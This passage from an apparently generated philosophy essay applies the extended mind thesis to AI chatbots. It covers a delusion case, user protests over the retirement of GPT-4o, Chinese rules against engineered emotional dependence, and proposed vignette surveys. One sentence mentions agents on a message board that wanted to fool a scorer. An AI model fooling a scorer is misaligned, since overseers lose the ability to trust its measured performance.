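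A single case can't show which of the two readings is right, or even that the chatbot made Chail worse. People who are becoming ill may withdraw from their friends and talk to a chatbot more, so heavy use could be a result of the illness. Researchers could compare patients who stop using a chatbot with similar patients who carry on. If the delusion faded faster in those who stopped, the chatbot was helping to maintain it. That would matter for treatment, but both Osler and a defender of the clinical reading would expect it, because removing encouragement should help whether or not the encouragement was part of the delusion.

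### When a model is withdrawn or changed

People notice when their chatbot disappears, as Otto would if someone took his notebook. Their protests are among the few records of what long-term users think they have lost. The largest protest followed OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o. Bye and Kuhlmann report that users were angry partly about how OpenAI did this, because the platform had drawn them into one continuous relationship and then ended it.

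Rules issued in China in 2026 prohibit companies from engineering emotional dependence. Bye and Kuhlmann report that large platforms responded by removing companion features altogether, and that millions of users lost the interactions they had built up.

The extended mind thesis gives us a reason to compare these two events. ChatGPT keeps memories with the user's account, so people who lost GPT-4o presumably still had their saved memories and old chats, and a newer model could use them. In Otto's terms, they kept the notebook, while the Chinese users lost something more like the notebook itself. If people cared most about the extended memory, we would expect losing it to upset them more than losing the model. No one has compared the two groups, which also differ in country, product and reasons for use. But the protests over GPT-4o suggest that many people missed the particular way it answered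 them. That fits Osler's idea of a chatbot as something like another person better than the idea of a chatbot as a store of memories.

Protests are a poor measure of how users felt, because the people who speak up select themselves. The retirement affected an estimated 800,000 people, but we do not know what share of them were upset, relieved or indifferent. The loss may also have differed greatly between them. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that some isolated users would talk to nobody if they did not talk to an AI.

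The changes that matter most on Clark and Chalmers's account may cause no reaction. Osler retells an example from the philosopher Robert Clowes in which Otto keeps a list of his favourite places in a phone app. An update replaces his list with a general top ten, and he follows the new one, thinking the choices are his. If the list held some of his beliefs, the company has changed them without his knowledge. He doesn't protest, because he trusts the app too much to notice. So when people rely on a resource as Otto does, their silence after a change is not evidence that they have lost nothing.

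### Asking people where the mind ends

A survey could reach people who do not protest. Researchers might ask them whether a phone, a notebook or an AI assistant is part of someone's mind, or have them judge a case described in a short story, called a vignette.

In 1988, the consumer researcher Russell Belk argued that people regard their possessions as part of themselves, citing burglary victims who felt that the thief had violated them personally. But the self in this sense includes more than the mind. A widow may feel that her wedding ring is part of who she is without thinking that it remembers anything for her. If researchers asked people only about the self, they would therefore count rings, houses and football clubs together with notebooks.

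In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural sentences about a company sounded. People accepted sentences saying that the company intended or believed something, but found it odd to say that the company was feeling upset. Clark and Chalmers similarly extend belief, but not conscious experience, beyond the person. Knobe and Prinz's result suggests that people would readily say that the agents on the July message board wanted to fool the scorer. It doesn't show whether they would mean this literally, since people also say that a car doesn't want to start.

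A good vignette study would separate judgements about minds from judgements about right and wrong. Half the participants would read that a fire destroys Otto's notebook, and the other half that a small brain injury erases the same addresses from Inga's memory. Both groups would say whether the person has lost any beliefs. In two further versions, someone would cause the loss on purpose, and participants would also rate how serious the wrong is. If people judge the two deliberate acts equally wrong but say that only Inga lost beliefs, they accept the moral claim about interfering with someone's resources without accepting the extended mind.

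Another pair of stories could test the asymmetry that Telakivi and colleagues noticed between Riku, whose helmet helps him read emotions, and Reko, whose planning assistant has taken over his decisions. Both stories would describe the same device, used every day in the same way, and differ only in whether it makes its owner's life better or worse. If people counted the device as part of its owner only when it helped, their judgments would depend on approval and not on any of the coupling conditions.

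Even a large and careful survey would not settle whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind. When most people classed whales as fish, a poll would have accurately measured what people believed, but it would not have shown whether whales were fish. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers argued that people ought to use the word "belief" in a way that includes Otto, because that would group together the cases that work alike. They said they were not arguing about how people normally use the word. A survey in which most people denied that Otto had the belief would show that this proposal departs from common usage, which they had already granted was possible.

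Survey results would bear more directly on the argument about rotating shapes, which relies on readers agreeing that using the neural implant counts as thinking. If most people did not agree, Clark would need another argument for that claim before he could use it to argue that using the button counts as thinking too.
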